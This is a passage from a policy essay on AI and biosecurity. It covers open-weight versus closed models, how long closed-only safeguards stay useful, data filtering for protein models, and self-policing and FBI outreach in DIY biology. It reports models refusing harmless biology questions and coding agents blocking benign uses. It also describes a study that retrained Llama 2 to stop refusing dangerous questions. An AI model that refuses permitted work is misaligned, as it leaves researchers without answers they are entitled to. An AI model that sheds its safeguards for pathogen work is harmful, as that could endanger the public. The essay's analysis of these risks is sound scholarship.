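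Supporters also say that physical work is the main obstacle. One participant with a degree in molecular biology suggested that a committed attacker would do better to take a university microbiology course, which offers training and equipment. The Active Site trial, in which most novices failed whether or not they had AI, partly supports this view. But Rodriguez and colleagues traced some of those failures to bad advice from the models, and newer models give better advice.

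The SecureBio researcher cited the spread of community labs as a sign that equipment is easier to get than people assume. That is true of ordinary equipment, but community labs also have other members and house rules, so their spread is weaker evidence of what someone could do unobserved.

Another argument is that defenders get the same tools. If a terrorist has a powerful open model, so do the police and the companies that make DNA, and defenders need a model that will discuss threats frankly in order to recognise them. The participant who made this argument guessed that equal improvements favour the defender in the long run, although new attacks may come faster than new defences at first. The participant therefore proposed giving defenders each new model early and releasing it to everyone else once the defenders had prepared. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers who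 find a flaw tell the software's maker before publishing it.

The writer who opened the debate agreed with the principle but replied that, in biology, attack is currently easier than defence. Screening of DNA orders was neither universal nor mandatory, and society lacked good monitoring for new pathogens and enough protective equipment. Fixing these gaps would take far longer than the 90 days software makers commonly get to fix a flaw. Teran similarly calls biological vulnerabilities "drastically harder to patch" than those in computers. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered.

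The two sides disagreed less than this exchange suggests. The same writer expected that, once those defences existed, a powerful open model would not make the world appreciably less safe from biological attack. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and whether anyone would use a delay to build the defences.

Concentrated control is also dangerous, because if only a few companies can offer capable models, they decide what everyone else may ask. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues at SecureBio proposed that developers carry insurance against catastrophic harm. A critic called this a ban in practice and argued that a similar rule in 1995 would have wiped out open-source software. The writer who opened the debate feared open weights, but still thought it would be a massive loss if people could use AI only through a few cautious, heavily regulated organisations.

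Researchers already run into a milder form of the problem. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to answer a question about preparing clinical samples. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered it. A specialist scored each of their answers at 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the closed Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence about which models are better at biology.

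Broader evidence suggests that refusals obstruct harmless work. In SecureBio's original test, every model answered at least 75 per cent of the harmless prompts. But when SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models through October and early November, one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of them before its rate jumped to 57 per cent. Many DIY biologists have no employer to vouch for them, and some may turn to open models simply to get an answer.

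Secrecy can also make risks harder to judge. Teran observes that companies may prevent some misuse by keeping their newest biological tools to themselves, but outsiders then know less about what the tools can do. A restriction therefore has drawbacks even when it works. That is a reason to keep it narrow, though it doesn't show that every model should be open.

### The experiment without a control group

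Much of the 2023 argument was about one experiment, in which Gopal and colleagues retrained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to stop refusing dangerous questions. Hackathon participants then had an hour to find out whether it would guide them through obtaining a pandemic virus. Critics objected that the experiment had no comparison group using only the internet. Without one, nobody could tell whether the model had provided anything a search engine would not.

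One co-author largely accepted this. The team had discussed an internet-only group beforehand and decided against it, and the co-author agreed that including one would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The co-author also conceded that the results did not show that the open models of the day significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but maintained that more capable models would. The writer who opened the debate, a colleague of the team, guessed that people without the model would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17 per cent.

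The experiment was used to support two claims that need different evidence. A single example is enough to show that someone can remove an open model's safeguards, whereas showing uplift requires a control group. The critics' objection was right about uplift but doesn't apply to the finding about safeguards.

Later trials did include internet-only groups, but they mostly tested the leading closed models, so their relevance to open models depends on how quickly those catch up.

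### How long does a closed-only safeguard last?

The usual way to measure the gap is to find how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for general ability on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, had put the average gap at four months for early 2026.

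*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public and by eight to ten months where they are private. The gap may be smaller on public questions because developers can tune a model to them, deliberately or not. If so, the private benchmarks give the better estimate.

The gap also differs between fields. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months that October.

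There is less evidence for biology. SecureBio says in its account of the refusal test that closed models are only about four months ahead, but the test measured refusals, not ability. Three to ten months is therefore a reasonable range for biology only if biological ability improves in step with general ability. Most of these comparisons also exclude unreleased models, so the gap to the strongest existing model is probably larger.

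If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models are six months behind, then by July anyone can get the same help from an open model, however good the closed model's safeguards are. The safeguards therefore restrict access to only the latest six months of progress. SecureBio concludes that even the most robust closed-model safeguards offer little practical security when capable and permissive open models are free to download.

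That conclusion is right about a determined person who knows the alternatives, but too strong for everyone else. People who casually ask a popular chatbot for something dangerous will still be refused, and some will stop there. A delay also helps if defenders use it. But Raschka's 93 days is almost exactly the notice period used in computer security, which the writer in the 2023 debate thought much too short for biology.

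The Active Site trial used models from mid-2025. Even with a ten-month gap, open-weight models of similar general ability were available by about mid-2026, so the trial's finding of little measurable benefit at the bench is some reassurance about them. More recent closed models are a greater worry. Anthropic issued its warning about Mythos 5 in June 2026, and an open-weight equivalent would arrive between September 2026 and April 2027 if the same range holds for biology.

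These dates assume that developers will keep publishing their best weights. They may not, and Teran notes that the Chinese company Alibaba may be moving from open to closed releases to make more money. But one developer that kept publishing its best weights would be enough to keep the gap short.

Developers can test for the worst case before they release a model. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described training the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company rated below its "High" level of biological capability. But o3 had also outdone most expert virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting questions, so a model rated below "High" could still have considerable knowledge. A test before release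 also covers only the methods known at the time, and anyone who later finds a better one can still apply it to the weights.

### Biological design tools

Refusals matter less for biological design tools because most have none. Users don't converse with a tool that predicts a protein's properties from its sequence, so there is no conversation in which they might reveal their purpose. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind on 1.4 per cent of the notable biological models that were not language models, compared with 95 per cent of frontier LLMs. AISI points out that design tools are also smaller than leading LLMs, which makes them easier to train, share and modify.

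The limits of general biological models offer some protection for now. Teran reports that these models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses and to handle cases unlike their training data. But they are becoming easier to use, as Sandbrink expected. According to Teran, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now operate them from plain instructions, although the agents' safeguards often block harmless uses.

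A developer could withhold the code or weights of a risky tool and publish only a description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines whether this still works when an AI agent may be able to recreate the tool from the description. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that withholding them gives limited protection, since a version of the model without safeguards exceeded the original tools' published results on some tasks.

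The other main option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises early evidence from two models. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, excluded viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

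Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested the approach more systematically in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2 protein models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at three tasks involving viral proteins: filling in hidden parts of a sequence, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch. The models largely kept their performance on other proteins.

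The loss was concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect humans, and it grew with model size. Both results are encouraging, because human viruses are the main concern and developers keep building larger models. But the protection did not last through further training on the relevant data, which took modest computing resources. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective" but not durable.

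Filtering is therefore only as secure as the data the developer left out. If anyone can download that data, someone else can finish the training. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the riskiest data itself. More than 100 researchers had endorsed some kind of data control at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover certain data about viruses, with stricter controls as the risk rises. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model what makes a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than its natural form.

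Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for the most sensitive data. Approved researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results can leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). The group also argues that data controls could help open-source AI, because developers would have less reason to withhold a model if the data needed to make it dangerous were hard to get.

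The proposal has two important weaknesses. It is aimed at new data, and nobody can recall what is already public. It also assumes that models' most dangerous abilities depend on experimental data about what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences.

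DIY biologists would keep open access to nearly everything they use, since they rarely work with dangerous viruses. Those who wanted restricted data would have to pass the same identity and training checks as professionals, which might be difficult without an institution's support.

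## How is self-policing in DIY biology meant to work?

When someone runs an AI model on their own computer, no company sees their questions, so other biologists may be the only people able to notice a problem. DIY biology has four arrangements for self-policing: codes of ethics, community lab rules, advice from biosafety professionals, and an FBI contact for anyone with concerns. All four began between 2009 and 2013, and the FBI contact exists only in the United States. The codes carry no penalties. Labs can turn someone away, but only the authorities can investigate that person.

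### The 2011 codes

DIYbio.org organised two congresses in 2011 to write a code of ethics for the movement. Delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics in May. In July, delegates from six American groups, including BioCurious and the Brooklyn community lab Genspace, met in San Francisco. Each congress produced a short draft, and DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* prints the two side by side.

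The two drafts share five principles: open access to biotechnology, transparency, public education, safe practices and peaceful purposes. *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* adds respect for the environment and a line praising tinkering as a source of insight and innovation. *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* has ten principles rather than seven, and much of the additional material concerns how biologists should treat other people. They should admit that they don't know everything, listen to concerns, answer honestly, and remain accountable for their actions and for upholding the code. The North American draft has no principle of accountability. The Europeans also wrote that people "must" use biotechnology only for peaceful purposes, where the North Americans wrote "should".

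Neither draft specifies where to report a breach, who would judge it or what would happen to the offender. DIYbio.org's account, *Codes*, calls the European goal an "aspirational" code, and nobody has formally revised either draft since 2011. A violator therefore faces only what other people decide to do, such as criticising them, refusing to work with them or barring them from a lab.

*Becoming biohackers* (Charisius, Friebe and Karberg, 2013) describes a plan for stricter self-policing by two German biohackers, Rüdiger Trojok and Lisa Thalheim. They proposed moratoria on certain experiments, a register, and voluntary lab inspections by other biohackers. When they presented this "web of trust" in London in 2011, some of the audience found it too restrictive. Jason Bobe, the co-founder of DIYbio.org, preferred general rules such as "do no harm", and the drafts are much closer to his idea.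 Inspections would at least have let someone else check some home labs, though only where the owner agreed.

The codes can do little to someone who ignores them, as the case of Josiah Zayner shows. In late 2015 Zayner began raising money online for kits that let people edit the genes of bacteria and yeast at home. The campaign video showed Petri dishes stored beside food in a refrigerator. Todd Kuiken, who had convened the congresses with Bobe, wrote in *Nature* in March 2016 that the campaign did not seem to comply with the code. By then Zayner had raised more than $62,000, six times the original goal. Scientific American reprinted the article as *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?*

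Other DIY biologists did not all side with Kuiken, and Zayner went on selling kits. When Koeng (2016), in *Governance*, shared the article on the DIYbio mailing list, a member called Pieter replied that Zayner's project embodied DIY biology better than a code from 2011 did. Kuiken had argued that rules work only if people develop and agree on them together. Pieter replied that, five years after the code, "together" no longer included everybody.

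Self-policing in DIY biology is informal partly by design. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, a study of the movement's ideals, treats the codes as a modest step towards oversight from below, in a movement where some leaders care more about the spirit of rules than the letter. This may suit people who share that spirit, but it leaves the practical work of control to the labs.

### What a community lab can control

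Community labs can decide whom to let in, and they have done so in different ways. *This Is a New Thing in the World* (2017), anthropologist Michael Scroggins's dissertation based on two years of fieldwork at BioCurious, describes Genspace as small, closely held and "policed" by the professional scientists who founded it. BioCurious set out to serve people with no laboratory training. The Guardian's *Manchester's MadLab spends time with the FBI* (2012) reports that anyone could sign up as a member.

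At an FBI workshop in Walnut Creek, California, in June 2012, an agent recalled that Genspace had used its discretion to turn away an applicant whose proposed research did not match what the lab did. The agent added that the applicant had done nothing bad, according to diyhpl.us' *Security issues session*, a rough live transcript of one of the panels.

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that once members are admitted, BioCurious requires everyone who works at its wet benches to take a safety orientation, whatever their education. It also keeps a list of approved organisms. Anyone who wants to use any other organism must apply to a safety committee, which can approve, change or reject the experiment. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* objected in 2017 that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training. The surveys of the community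 found many people with science degrees, but a degree does not guarantee good safety habits, which is presumably why BioCurious requires the orientation for everyone.

Genspace works at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which is for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill. In December 2011 it recruited an outside advisory board from universities, government and industry. According to Kuiken in *DIYbio*, the board reviews whether certain projects are appropriate, checks that the lab follows the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA, and helps it minimize hazardous chemicals. A Genspace representative at Walnut Creek said that anything questionable went to the board, whose members included professors from Harvard and MIT.

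Not every group had such a board. London Hackspace's *Biohacking Code of Conduct*, a set of draft notes, suggests asking another DIY biology group for its opinion before doing an experiment. The notes also suggest, as a possible alternative, just telling people to obey the law, and they include the maxim "don't summon something you can't dismiss".

Project review tests whether an experiment is safe as its author describes it. Someone with bad intentions could describe a different experiment, so detection also depends on other members noticing when the work on the bench doesn't match the proposal. Labs try to make mismatches easy to spot, and BioCurious even used see-through storage boxes. But other members may still not be watching. At Walnut Creek, a participant asked what the FBI expected of people who run a community lab, and pointed out that "we're not keeping tabs on everybody in the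 lab".

Enforcing house rules also causes friction. One chapter of Scroggins's dissertation covers disputes between the BioCurious board and its members, including a case in which safety became a way to claim power within the lab. A complaint that a member is "unsafe" may therefore really be about something else.

None of this reaches people who work at home. For them, DIYbio.org and the Woodrow Wilson Center launched a service called Ask a Biosafety Expert in January 2013. Anyone in the world could submit a question anonymously and get an answer from a professional within about a day. Kuiken described it as a way to help people work safely through personal responsibility rather than control. The service could advise only people who asked, and the experts could not follow up on anonymous questions.

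The service has since closed. DIYbio.org's *Safety* page states only that it "ran for several years" and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the Wilson Center project behind the partnership. During the COVID-19 pandemic, JOGL, an online platform for DIY science, formed its own Biosafety Advisory Board with outside experts and published guidelines. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* describes this as a significant achievement that built on a decade of earlier efforts, which outside money had largely supported. Unlike monitoring by fellow members, expert advice has usually needed grant funding.

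### The FBI's sentinels

Outside the lab, self-policing depends on the FBI. The bureau set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006. Each of the bureau's 56 field offices has at least one coordinator, a special agent trained to handle chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats. Coordinators introduce themselves to universities, companies and community labs before anything goes wrong.

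Part of the coordinator's job is to protect amateurs from other officials. Sean Donahue, the coordinator for the San Francisco area, said at Walnut Creek that a lab reporting stolen equipment might alarm local police, who would not understand what they saw there. In 2004, the artist Steve Kurtz's home laboratory had alarmed police and led to a bioterrorism investigation. Donahue could vouch for BioCurious in advance and offered to put labs in touch with public health officials.

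The relationship grew out of iGEM, the student competition, which the FBI began sponsoring in 2009. iGEM barred amateur teams that year, but people from community labs were competing again by 2015. Motherboard's *Why Is The FBI Reaching Out To Student Bioengineers?* describes agents telling students about past biological attacks and asking them to watch for suspicious activity. Some teams have also worked with the FBI to help biotech companies find weaknesses in their safeguards. Sponsoring iGEM lets the FBI meet young biologists before they move on to universities, companies and home labs.

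The Walnut Creek workshop was the FBI's third with DIY biologists and the first with many foreign participants. About 60 people from America, Europe and Asia spent two days in presentations and a third day at BioCurious, where FBI agents and biohackers altered bacteria to glow green. In opening remarks that diyhpl.us transcribed, Craig Fair of the San Francisco office called the amateurs partners and asked them to be a "first-line defense" against bad actors. Nathaniel Head, the agent who organised the event, spoke of separating white hats from black hats.

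Edward You, also of the FBI, supplied the theory. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, he contrasts biology with nuclear weapons. Nuclear materials are scarce and regulated, and few people have the expertise to use them. Biological materials and equipment are common and the science is open, so the government can guard much less. It also struggles to predict where the science is going. He argues that the medical rule "do no harm" should become "not on my watch", and proposes a "network of sentinels", scientists who know what normal work looks like and raise the alarm when they see something else.

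Amateurs are a small part of this network, which also includes universities and companies. You's version for community labs is a neighbourhood watch for members who behave strangely and for outsiders who might steal a lab's technology or recruit someone inside it. The idea puts a heavy burden on volunteers. As early as 2010, in remarks transcribed by diyhpl.us, You said that policy could not keep up with the science and that biosecurity was really up to the community.

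### Making a report

Put together, the advice that members received at Walnut Creek amounts to a short ladder:

1. Discuss the worry with the people who run the lab.
2. If they are unsure about the science, ask a biosafety professional. Kuiken recommended the expert service, then about to open, as this first outside step.
3. If the professional says the work should not happen, or the lab cannot settle the matter, telephone the local FBI coordinator.
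4. The coordinator makes basic checks, such as whether the person has a criminal record and is a genuine researcher.
5. In a serious case the coordinator can call on FBI headquarters, its laboratory and the public health authorities.

Now that the expert service has closed, a lab without its own advisers has to find a professional some other way. Outreach continued for years after the workshop. Future Grind's 2019 podcast *Bio and the FBI with Supervisory Special Agent Edward You* covers how biohackers can contact a coordinator.

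The FBI has been less clear about when to call. Donahue said there was no definitive line, but wanted to hear when a concern went beyond what a lab could handle, or when someone was working with a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins that US law restricts. Edward You set a much lower threshold, hoping people would call to say "it may not mean much but this doesn't look right". Notes on diyhpl.us (2011) from a meeting the previous year record a similar request to tell the bureau when something seemed wrong.

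In an exercise at Walnut Creek, FBI agents described an imaginary biohacker called Deb, who sneaked castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, into a community lab and picked aggressive political arguments with other members. The agents were emphatic that Deb should be reported. In the next slide, she had left to work secretly at home, and she was later arrested while newspapers called her a biohacker. Head admitted that the bureau knew of no real case like Deb's. But the story illustrates a weakness of self-policing, which is that members can report only what they see before such a person leaves.

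A low bar for reporting also puts innocent people under suspicion. Suppose one person in a community of 3,500 is planning harm, and members would report that person 90 per cent of the time but would also mistakenly report 2 per cent of everyone else. The FBI would then receive about 70 mistaken reports and at most one correct one. These figures are invented, but when real offenders are this rare, mistaken reports will outnumber correct ones unless members are almost never wrong. The resulting background checks would burden the 70 people more than the FBI. This is the best argument for starting with colleagues and a biosafety professional, who can clear up a misunderstanding without creating a police record.

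The third step is missing outside the United States. Edward You said that no other country's police had an equivalent of the coordinator. At Walnut Creek, one Dutch participant complained that they did not know whom to contact at home, and another joked that the Dutch should not have to commit a crime to get some attention.

### The case for norms

Supporters of self-policing argue first that lab members see what an inspector cannot. An inspector sees only what is there on the day of the visit, while the person at the next bench sees months of work, hears the conversation around it and knows whether the stated purpose makes sense. Kuiken argues that DIY biology's culture of responsibility, collaborative style and open labs "reduce, if not eliminate" the most alarming scenarios.

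Lalitha Sundaram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that debates about regulation overlook how much oversight DIY labs already have. *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021) asks policymakers whether unregulated work must be unsafe and whether official oversight necessarily makes practice safer. These are good questions for anyone who assumes that regulation makes professional labs safe, but they don't show that informal oversight catches deliberate misuse. Catching misuse is harder than preventing accidents because the person responsible is hiding it.

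The case for self-policing also depends on trust. Piers Millett, who then worked on the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations, told the workshop that he did not need to know personally what every amateur was doing. He was more reassured that other members of the community knew, and that someone planning to make a flu virus would mention it to them first. He had seen secretive people become much more open over a few years as they built relationships. Ellen Jorgensen, the president of Genspace, wanted to draw people in by offering equipment and resources they would want to use.

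This incentive addresses the problem of home labs better than any rule in the codes, because it gives people who work alone a reason to come where others can see them. It works on people who want better equipment or company, but it is less likely to sway someone who wants privacy for a bad reason.

Supporters also claim that norms can develop faster than laws. Kuiken notes that DIY biologists wrote their codes when the movement had only one shared laboratory. Professional science was slower in two cases. Much of the debate about experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals came after researchers had done the work and sent it to journals. The US National Academy of Sciences did not seriously discuss gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, until a team had published a demonstration in fruit flies. You adds that scientists in contact with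 the FBI had flagged gene editing as a concern early on.

The codes are now weak evidence that self-policing is fast. The delegates wrote them quickly, but their successors have not changed them in 15 years, even as cheap gene editing and then AI arrived. The lab rules are better evidence, since a safety committee can change its list of approved organisms at its next meeting.

Kuiken concedes that norms will have little effect on rogue individuals who intend harm, but replies that such people could just as easily work in a government, university or company lab. That is a fair defence of DIY biologists against prejudice, but not of self-policing, because it means only that the same gap exists elsewhere. Some sympathetic scientists have asked for more than self-policing. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, a 2023 legal review, quotes Landrain and colleagues' demand for a "binding"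 way to handle safety in DIY biology, though the review itself finds the existing framework, with its emphasis on self-regulation, adequate for now.

Kuiken, Sundaram, Jorgensen and Millett made these arguments before AI models could help much with laboratory work, and none of them was addressing AI, so applying their case to it is an inference. Some of the case applies easily, since a member at the next bench can see an experiment whether its design came from a textbook or a chatbot. But in 2016 Kuiken also relied on DIY biologists lacking the knowledge to use gene editing dangerously, and AI may weaken that part of the argument.

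Zayner argues for DIY biology on different grounds, claiming that people have a right to the tools whether or not a community supervises them. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, he wants to make genetic engineering accessible to everyone, not just "white, upper-middle class people". Pocket reports that he is also frustrated with federal officials, in a country where a new drug can take ten years to reach patients.

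The argument for access is strongest when the risk falls on a consenting adult, but Zayner has had doubts even about that case. In October 2017, while drinking Scotch at a live-streamed event, he injected his arm with DNA meant to enhance his muscles. Symons records in *Biohacking* that Zayner later regretted it and said "somebody is going to end up hurt eventually". A right to experiment on oneself does not extend to work that could infect other people, so the argument for access does not settle the biosecurity question.

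### Neighbours or informants?

The FBI's role has drawn the sharpest objections. Trojok told Charisius and colleagues that asking biohackers to report suspicious activity recalled the methods of the Stasi, the East German secret police, and that biohacking was "a civilian business". He also wanted biohackers to inspect one another's labs, so his objection was to who received the information, not to monitoring itself. A fellow biohacker who finds a problem during an inspection can help to fix it, but the police may open a file.

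Scroggins, who attended the workshop, noticed how often agents stressed that they belonged to a "new FBI". *DIYbio and the "New FBI"* describes a shift from breaking down doors and handcuffing people to wanting "to get to know you". In his account, the new bureau is an intelligence organisation that collects and classifies information about threats it forecasts. If Scroggins is right, a friendly chat between a lab manager and a coordinator is intelligence gathering, even when nobody suspects a crime.

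The critics also object that outreach confuses safety with security. Community labs worry mostly about accidents, such as spills, waste and infections, and people need to be able to admit to those. A participant at Walnut Creek pointed out how hard it is for investigators to tell an accident from an attack or from ordinary science. If the outside contact is a counterterrorism agent, a member who has made a mistake may keep quiet, which would harm biosafety without improving biosecurity.

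It is also not obvious why amateurs should receive so much attention. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, based on fieldwork among synthetic biologists, found that discussions of risk routinely turned to outsiders, with DIY biohackers as the standard example, as though nobody in a government, university or company lab could be malicious. In a session transcribed by diyhpl.us, a questioner asked why the FBI was focused on amateurs when hundreds of them were active, compared with some 30,000 to 40,000 people taking doctorates in biology.

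Head replied that it was not. He said the bureau had visited about 20 universities to talk about biosecurity, but many academics did not want agents in the room. The bureau valued the amateurs, he said, because they were willing to talk. A representative of DNA 2.0, which makes synthetic DNA, supported him, saying the company was in daily or weekly contact with law enforcement because its risks were so much higher.

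In response to concerns about surveillance, the FBI said it did not want to regulate or raid anyone. Donahue said he did not turn up unannounced or check a lab's equipment, and Head called additional regulation the last thing the bureau wanted. A spokeswoman told Charisius and colleagues that the FBI was not watching or investigating any biohacker lab. American labs also got help in return, as when the bureau helped Genspace deal with the local fire and health authorities. Mac Cowell, the other founder of DIYbio.org, saw a chance for the community to shape its own regulation, and credited the FBI's generosity for the meeting. But he noted that an outside authority was bringing everyone together, and said the community had to drive the effort itself.

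The assurance about surveillance rests on the FBI's word, and Charisius and colleagues, who were biohackers as well as journalists, added drily that this was "the official line, anyway". Megan Palmer, a Stanford researcher who worked on the bureau's outreach and thought it was going well, told Motherboard that the relationship had not yet faced a "triggering event". She meant that people might fall ill and biologists come under suspicion, or that biologists might discover the FBI had been watching them a little too closely. Either could destroy the trust that makes people willing to call the FBI.

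## Has the community detected and reported misuse?

No one is publicly known to have used a community lab to prepare a biological attack. But no well-documented public case shows DIY biologists detecting someone who planned one either, so the clean record is weak evidence that self-policing works. In the best-known American cases of hidden or suspicious biological work, the alarm came from a customer, a code-enforcement officer, a cleaner and a supplier's staff.

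### The favourable evidence

The 2013 survey by Grushkin and colleagues is the main evidence that DIY biologists work where others can see them. It put 92 per cent of respondents in group spaces, but that figure covers everyone who did not work only at home, including people in university, company and government labs. The published breakdown of workplaces covers 267 people. About 199 of them, or 75 per cent, used a community lab or hackerspace at least some of the time. (The breakdown lists one person who worked solely in a professional lab, but the survey's other totals imply that there were about 32.)

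About 38 per cent of people also worked in more than one place, and a few carried parts of their experiments between sites, so colleagues in a shared lab may see only part of a project.

Grushkin and colleagues could not establish what the twelve respondents who had worked above the lowest safety level had done, or where. One claimed to work with pit vipers and another to be developing a system for detecting influenza. These answers may be innocent, but the survey had no way to check them, and anyone with something to hide could have left it out. The questions covered people's backgrounds, experiments and workplaces, so the survey provides evidence about their opportunity to notice misuse but not about whether they had noticed any.

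Three years later, participants in a workshop held by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, concluded that self-regulation of community labs was working well so far, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The laboratory had invited people from community labs and young companies, regulators, and scientists like its own to discuss several plausible scenarios (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2016). The laboratory's *Independent Biotechnology* covers biology done without government funding, from private home labs to start-ups, and notes that crowdfunding brings looser management oversight.

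This was an informed opinion, but some of the participants were judging their own self-regulation, and they were discussing scenarios rather than inspecting labs. They also expected an "unfortunate incident" to become more likely as the community grew. They thought the threat from a lone biohacker was probably much exaggerated, but their reason concerned ability rather than oversight, since the usual scenario requires amateurs to do at home what professionals could not yet do in institutions. The workshop recommended, among other things, that DIY labs create a code of conduct. DIYbio.org had published two drafts five years earlier, which suggests that they had not become working rules everywhere.

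When CTC at West Point asked the FBI's Edward You whether any leads had come out of DIY labs, he replied that there had been "no identified threats". The amateurs had instead told the FBI where biological technology was heading, which helped it think about future vulnerabilities. That is useful, but members would find it harder to report a friend. He also said that the bureau's outreach had led to "very rapid reporting" in cases of a potential criminal act, but he was talking about its partnerships with scientists in general.

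Outsiders can confirm that the FBI met DIY biologists, that labs have rules and that lab managers know whom to call, but they cannot find out how many people have called, how many of those calls were mistaken or how the bureau responded. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a mistaken report may name an innocent person. But the FBI could publish yearly totals without naming anyone, which would at least show whether people were reporting concerns.

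The few public accounts are hard to interpret. For example, when Genspace turned away an applicant whose project did not fit the lab, it may have prevented misuse or politely refused a harmless person, and nobody can now tell which.

### How much a clean record proves

A record with no incidents limits how common misuse can be. Suppose that each person has the same small chance, p, of misusing biology in any given year. The chance of seeing no cases in n person-years is then (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls below 5 per cent when pn is greater than about 3, which would make a clean record surprising, so the upper limit on p, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

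The largest published estimate of the American community is 30,000 people, so ten years without a case would amount to 300,000 person-years. The upper limit is therefore 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year.

Among 30,000 people, this limit allows up to 0.3 cases a year, or about one every three years. With 3,500 people, which is closer to the 2013 estimate, the limit for each person rises to about 1 in 12,000 a year, but the limit for the whole community stays the same. Counting people who only read about biohacking therefore makes the average member look safer without making an incident any less likely.

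The limit is the highest rate that fits the record, and the true rate may be far lower. A limit of one case every three years would be good enough for most kinds of crime, but not for an event that could start an epidemic, because even one case would be too many. To bring the limit down to one case a century, the record would have to cover 300 years without a case.

The calculation also assumes that every case becomes known. A large outbreak would be hard to miss, although investigators might not be able to trace its origin. An abandoned attempt in a garage could easily remain unknown. If only one attempt in ten became known, the upper limit on the rate of attempts would be ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000 per person per year.

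A very low rate of misuse would not prove that members are good at detecting it. The record would be clean if nobody had ever tried to misuse a community lab, or if several people had tried, failed for lack of skill and gone unnoticed. A detection rate is the number of cases caught divided by the total number of cases, and here both may be zero. One staged test, run with the agreement of a lab's managers, would reveal more about detection than another year without reported misuse.

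The limit also depends on which years are counted, because most of the clean record comes from a time when AI could give amateurs little help. If only the past two years resemble the present, 30,000 people provide 60,000 person-years and the limit rises to 1 in 20,000. Even if AI doesn't make anyone more malicious, more of the people who attempt misuse might succeed. A record made up largely of years when attempts would have failed is a poor guide to how many would succeed with AI's help.

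### Self-injection in public

The self-injections of 2017 and 2018 were public, so they tested whether disapproval would change what people did rather than whether the community could detect a problem.

Guerrini, Spencer and Zettler (2019), in *DIY CRISPR*, describe what prompted Josiah Zayner to inject himself in October 2017. He was leading a conference workshop on how to modify oneself with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, with a syringe and a stack of how-to pamphlets on a table beside him. Halfway through, somebody in the audience asked what was stopping him from following his own instructions, and he picked up the syringe and did so. His peers' first influence on him that day was therefore to encourage him.

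Marcy Darnovsky, who runs a watchdog group on genetic technologies, feared that Zayner's "bad-boy celebrity status" would inspire imitators. One scholar worried that such demonstrations would provoke so much regulation that more careful citizen scientists would have to stop. The founder of a community lab had already complained in 2016 about Zayner's cavalier attitude to safety. Other experts doubted that the injection could work, because effective gene editing would need better materials and a better laboratory.

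The fear of imitators was reasonable. Zayner claimed that in the days afterwards he received "literally hundreds" of emails from people who wanted to do the same. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, the head of a small biotech company, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment on stage at a conference in Texas.

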